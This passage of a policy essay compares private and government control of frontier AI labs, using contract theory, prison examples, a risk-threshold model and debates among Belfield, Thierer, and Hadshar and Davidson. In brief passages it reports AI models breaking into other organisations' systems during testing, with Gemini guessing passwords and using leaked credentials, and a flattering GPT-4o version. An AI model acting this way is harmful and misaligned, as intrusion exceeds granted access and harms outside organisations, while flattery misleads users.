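The 1997 paper's main application is private prisons. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but most concerned procedures, such as having a written policy, rather than results. In Tennessee, state evaluators rated two public prisons and one private prison very high in quality. Over fifteen months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners, while the public ones reported 21 and 51. The evaluators played this down because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

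A private detention centre in New Jersey did much worse. Its operator, ESMOR, won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages, and the terms let it hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The gaps in the contract were only part of the problem. ESMOR had also given the guards less training than the contract required, and the government had failed to enforce the terms.

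Hart and colleagues treat regulation as a kind of contract, so the same limits apply to an AI law.

| A rule can require | A rule cannot easily require |
| --- | --- |
| Running a named test before release | Searching for dangers that no test covers |
| Blocking a model above a set score | Reading an ambiguous result honestly |
| A minimum number of safety staff | Able staff working on the right problem |
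| A channel for reporting concerns | Taking a tester's vague doubt seriously |
| Reporting a break-in within 48 hours | Looking through old records for break-ins |

It can be hard to define in advance which AI abilities should trigger a safety response. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, noted that Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would put a model in its next danger category, although it expected to reach that category within two years. xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. New abilities can also surprise the people who built the model.

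Hastings-Woodhouse was writing about a project run by the US government, which would have the same gap because the science of testing models is immature whoever owns them. A public laboratory would have an advantage only if its managers had less reason to exploit the gap. In the meantime, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting cautious limits and requiring staff to report dangerous abilities well before the project would have to pause.

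### Bribes, patronage and generals

Hart and colleagues' basic model assumes an honest government. They then consider two kinds of dishonesty with opposite effects. A politician who takes bribes or campaign contributions will privatise too much, because a company will pay for a profitable contract, while a would-be public manager won't pay for a job that can disappear the next day. A politician who uses public jobs to reward supporters will privatise too little. Anyone deciding whether to privatise therefore needs to know whether corruption or patronage is the bigger problem in their country.

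For American AI in 2026, company money looks like the stronger pressure. The companies' leaders spent heavily on elections, while voters mostly rejected the data centres that a politician might once have offered as a favour. This suggests that politicians who put their own interests first would rather leave frontier AI in private hands than take it over, regardless of which is safer, but it doesn't show that anybody bought a decision.

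Neither kind of dishonesty covers partisan use. The paper comes closest when it considers who should own an army. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general immediately, but if a private company held the country's nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. The case for private ownership is stronger in weapons design, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and private firms have stronger incentives to invent. Building a frontier model resembles designing a weapon, while deciding who may use it is more like commanding an army. This suggests that private companies should build the models and the government should control their most dangerous uses.

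The argument assumes that the traitor is subordinate to the government. If the president is the one abusing the model, the power to dismiss people quickly makes the abuse easier, and American presidents have more of that power after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### The risk at which each owner waits

The private owner in the basic model bears none of the damage to quality. Real owners bear some of it, through lawsuits and lost customers if they are companies, or lost votes if they are politicians. Suppose a model has a chance p of causing a disaster that does harm H, and a delay would remove the danger. If the owner bears a share s of the harm, releasing now costs the owner p × s × H on average. If waiting costs the owner D, a self-interested owner waits only when

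p > D / (s × H)

The formula gives the lowest risk at which an owner will wait. The numbers below are invented, and the harm is 1,000 in every row.

| Who decides | Cost of waiting | Share of the harm | Waits above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society as a whole | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| A firm | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| A politician in an ordinary year | 3 | 20% | 1.5% |
| A politician just before an election | 30 | 5% | 60% |

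In this example, a politician in an ordinary year expects a good deal of blame for a disaster and loses little by waiting, because the revenue isn't theirs. Just before an election, the delay is embarrassing, and most of the harm would come after the vote.

The firm and the politician make different mistakes. Releasing a model with a 10% chance of disaster causes an expected harm of 100 but avoids the harm of 10 from a delay, so society is worse off by 90. The firm always releases this model, while the politician releases it only before an election. If a quarter of the politician's decisions fall in that period, the average loss is 22.5. A model with a 30% chance of disaster is too risky for the firm, but the politician still releases it before an election, at a loss of 290, or 72.5 on average.

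With these numbers, political pressure does more harm overall only if models with a 30% risk are nearly as common as models with a 10% risk (at least 93 for every 100). The 30% models are probably much rarer, so the firm does more harm overall, though the politician still makes the worst single decision.

### What would reverse the order

Five changes to the example would close the gap between the firm and the ordinary-year politician, or change which of them is right.

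| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The law makes the firm bear two-thirds of the harm | The firm waits above 1.5%, like the politician |
| All rivals must wait too, so that waiting costs the firm only 0.75 | The firm waits above 1.5% |
| A race with China raises the politician's cost of waiting to 40 | The politician waits only above 20%, like the firm |
| Secrecy cuts the politician's share of the harm to 1.5% | The politician waits only above 20% |
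| A delay costs society 200 instead of 10 | 20% becomes the right threshold, so the firm is right and the politician too cautious |

Liability is limited because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose the firm is worth 50 and the harm is 10,000. The risk above which the firm should wait falls to 0.1%, but it still waits only above 20%. Liability can therefore make labs careful about medium-sized accidents but does little about the very largest. Requiring every rival to wait doesn't have this limit, which is a good reason to prefer rules that bind the whole industry.

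A state laboratory is quite likely to face both a race and secrecy. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson warn that if a government merged the labs to beat China, it might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. The government would have justified the merger to voters by the need for speed.

The last row of the table shows the most important objection to assuming that caution does no harm. With the original numbers, withholding a safe model causes society a loss of only 10, far less than releasing a dangerous one would. But if advanced AI would soon cure common diseases, each delay would do much more harm. Someone who expects benefits on that scale and a small chance of disaster can reasonably think that politicians' excessive caution is the greater danger to the public.

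The formula's real values are very hard to determine. By the rough estimate given earlier, a six-week delay might cost Anthropic $2.6 billion a quarter, or about $10 billion over a year. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic should wait whenever the risk of disaster is above about 0.7%. But if investors treated the delay as a permanent 16% loss of value, the threshold would be 16%. The distortion therefore depends heavily on what investors believe about the delay.

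According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its six-week delay. One day's trading is weak evidence that waiting does a lab little financial harm. The harm may also be growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals are speeding up too, a week of delay now puts a lab further behind than it did a year ago.

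### Five points of comparison

| | Revenue pressure | Political pressure | Which looks worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual size | Present at every release | Often small, larger near elections and in crises | Revenue |
| Worst case | A rushed model causes a catastrophe | The same, or leaders use a model to stay in power | Politics |
| Do rivals err together? | Often, because each fears falling behind | Less often, unless one government controls every lab | Revenue |
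| How soon outsiders notice | Days to months | From a day to decades | Politics |
| Can the error be undone? | Yes, unless the model escapes or others have copies | Yes, while elections remain free | Unclear |

New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so every safety decision that affects a launch also affects its income. Elections happen only every few years, but political pressure can be constant too, as it was on NASA's flight schedule in the 1980s. Revenue pressure probably does less damage under a strong regulator, as the sales of American reactors suggest, but AI companies don't have one.

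Commercial and political pressure carry similar worst-case risks of accidents, since either could lead to the release of a model that nobody can control. The worst case for deliberate abuse is more serious under political pressure, because a head of state, unlike a company chief, already commands an army.

In 2026, four competing developers had the same kind of failure within a few months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during testing. These failures may reflect a shared technical weakness as much as shared haste, but all four developers were working to similar deadlines with similar methods.

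Competition can also encourage safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivals have reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research to look responsible. Governments are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, because they hold elections in different years. This helps only if several governments have capable models. If Washington controlled every Western lab, one bad decision would affect them all.

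Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents itself, about a week before OpenAI announced that it was responsible. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A government has a stronger way to hide mistakes than any company, because it can make disclosure a crime. People living near the Hanford nuclear site waited 37 years to learn about the radioactive release of 1949. But governments are much worse at hiding changes to a public service than at hiding mistakes, and reporters noticed the new refusals on America.gov within a day.

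**Undoing the error.** OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days. No company can recall a model that others have copied, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that losing control of an AI more powerful than people would be irreversible. Political mistakes often last until the next election, and contracts can outlast the people who sign them. Hart and colleagues note that a government can replace a public manager quickly, but privatisation locks it into the bad terms that a lazy or corrupt politician agreed to. A leader who used AI to end free elections would remove the usual way of correcting political errors.

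### The case that revenue is worse

Schneier and Sanders argue that a lab has very little time to earn back a model's cost, and that prices are lower because the best models perform alike. Business customers are also learning to use less AI. Schneier and Sanders add that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own governance rules require them to put the mission before profit, but that nobody thinks they do. That is an exaggeration, because both companies paused some work in 2026, though mostly after accidents.

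Belfield supports part of this case. He ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| | Private | National | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Companies come last on safety because competitors, shareholders and limited cash push them to release quickly, and because they don't have to bear the risks they impose on others. A national project comes last on misuse because it concentrates so much power. The rankings are Belfield's judgement, offered as a contribution to an open debate. He does not add up the ranks, but doing so gives private and national projects 16 each and the allied project 10, where lower is better. The allied project does best on five of the seven qualities and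 worst on feasibility.

The ranking also shows why people reach opposite answers from the same facts. Commercial pressure mainly makes accidents more likely, while political pressure mainly raises the risk of misuse. Someone who takes a safety mission to mean preventing accidents will worry more about commercial pressure. But misuse can also cause large-scale harm, so an answer has to include an estimate of how likely accidents and misuse each are.

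### The case that politics is worse

In his essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer worries less about accidents than about who controls information. He argues that once officials have a say in a developer's business, decisions about how a model behaves and what it may answer become political, and officials can penalise groups and ideas they dislike. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, head of a free speech organisation, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort the production of knowledge.

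As with capture, this is a stronger argument against a state monopoly than against a public laboratory with private rivals. Thierer's own example of political abuse involves private companies. He accuses Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. If Thierer is right, private ownership did not protect the broadcasters from political pressure. It did not keep politics out of the government's treatment of Anthropic either.

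Hadshar and Davidson make a better argument for the same conclusion. A single government project could have checks on its power, such as letting many companies sell access to its models, but these checks would be policies that a government could abandon. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, whatever the current government prefers. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful. Commercial distortion may be more common, but governments can regulate companies, and no comparable authority oversees a state project.

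The US government could regulate private AI labs, but it has so far relied mostly on a voluntary accord. If the choice is between an unregulated private lab and a state lab with weak checks, the possibility of regulation is only a weak argument for the private lab.

### When the state depends on the labs

Politicians can also come to share the companies' interest in revenue. Belfield wrote in 2024 that technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Much of that value depended on AI, and he thinks no US government would want to bring the stock market down by stopping companies from profiting from AI. He uses this to argue for a partnership with companies rather than nationalisation, but it also gives a government a financial reason not to order a long delay.

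In the example, suppose that falling AI shares add 7 to the politician's cost of waiting. In an ordinary year, the cost rises from 3 to 10 and the threshold for waiting rises from 1.5% to 5%. Just before an election, the cost rises from 30 to 37 and the threshold rises from 60% to 74%. The politician hasn't taken a bribe or broken any rule, but is responding to voters who dislike losing money.

Public shareholdings would add to this, particularly once a government had promised voters money from them. In June 2026, Trump presented a government stake in AI companies as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that such stakes turn the government from a neutral referee into one with "a personal stake in the teams". Trump said on 23 November that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems,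 such as accusations of insider trading. The worry is reasonable, because officials who decide on export licences and model releases know things about these companies that other investors don't.

Sometimes the two pressures counteract each other. Public alarm in 2026 gave politicians a reason to investigate the labs, and the threat of new laws probably helped the labs justify their pauses to investors. This works while voters worry more about AI than about their savings. A stock market crash before an election could quickly reverse it, since the government and the labs would then both want the next model on sale.

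The separate, non-voting fund that Kalash proposes would not stop ministers from caring about the share price. They would care even if the government owned no shares, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market, where Americans invest their pensions.
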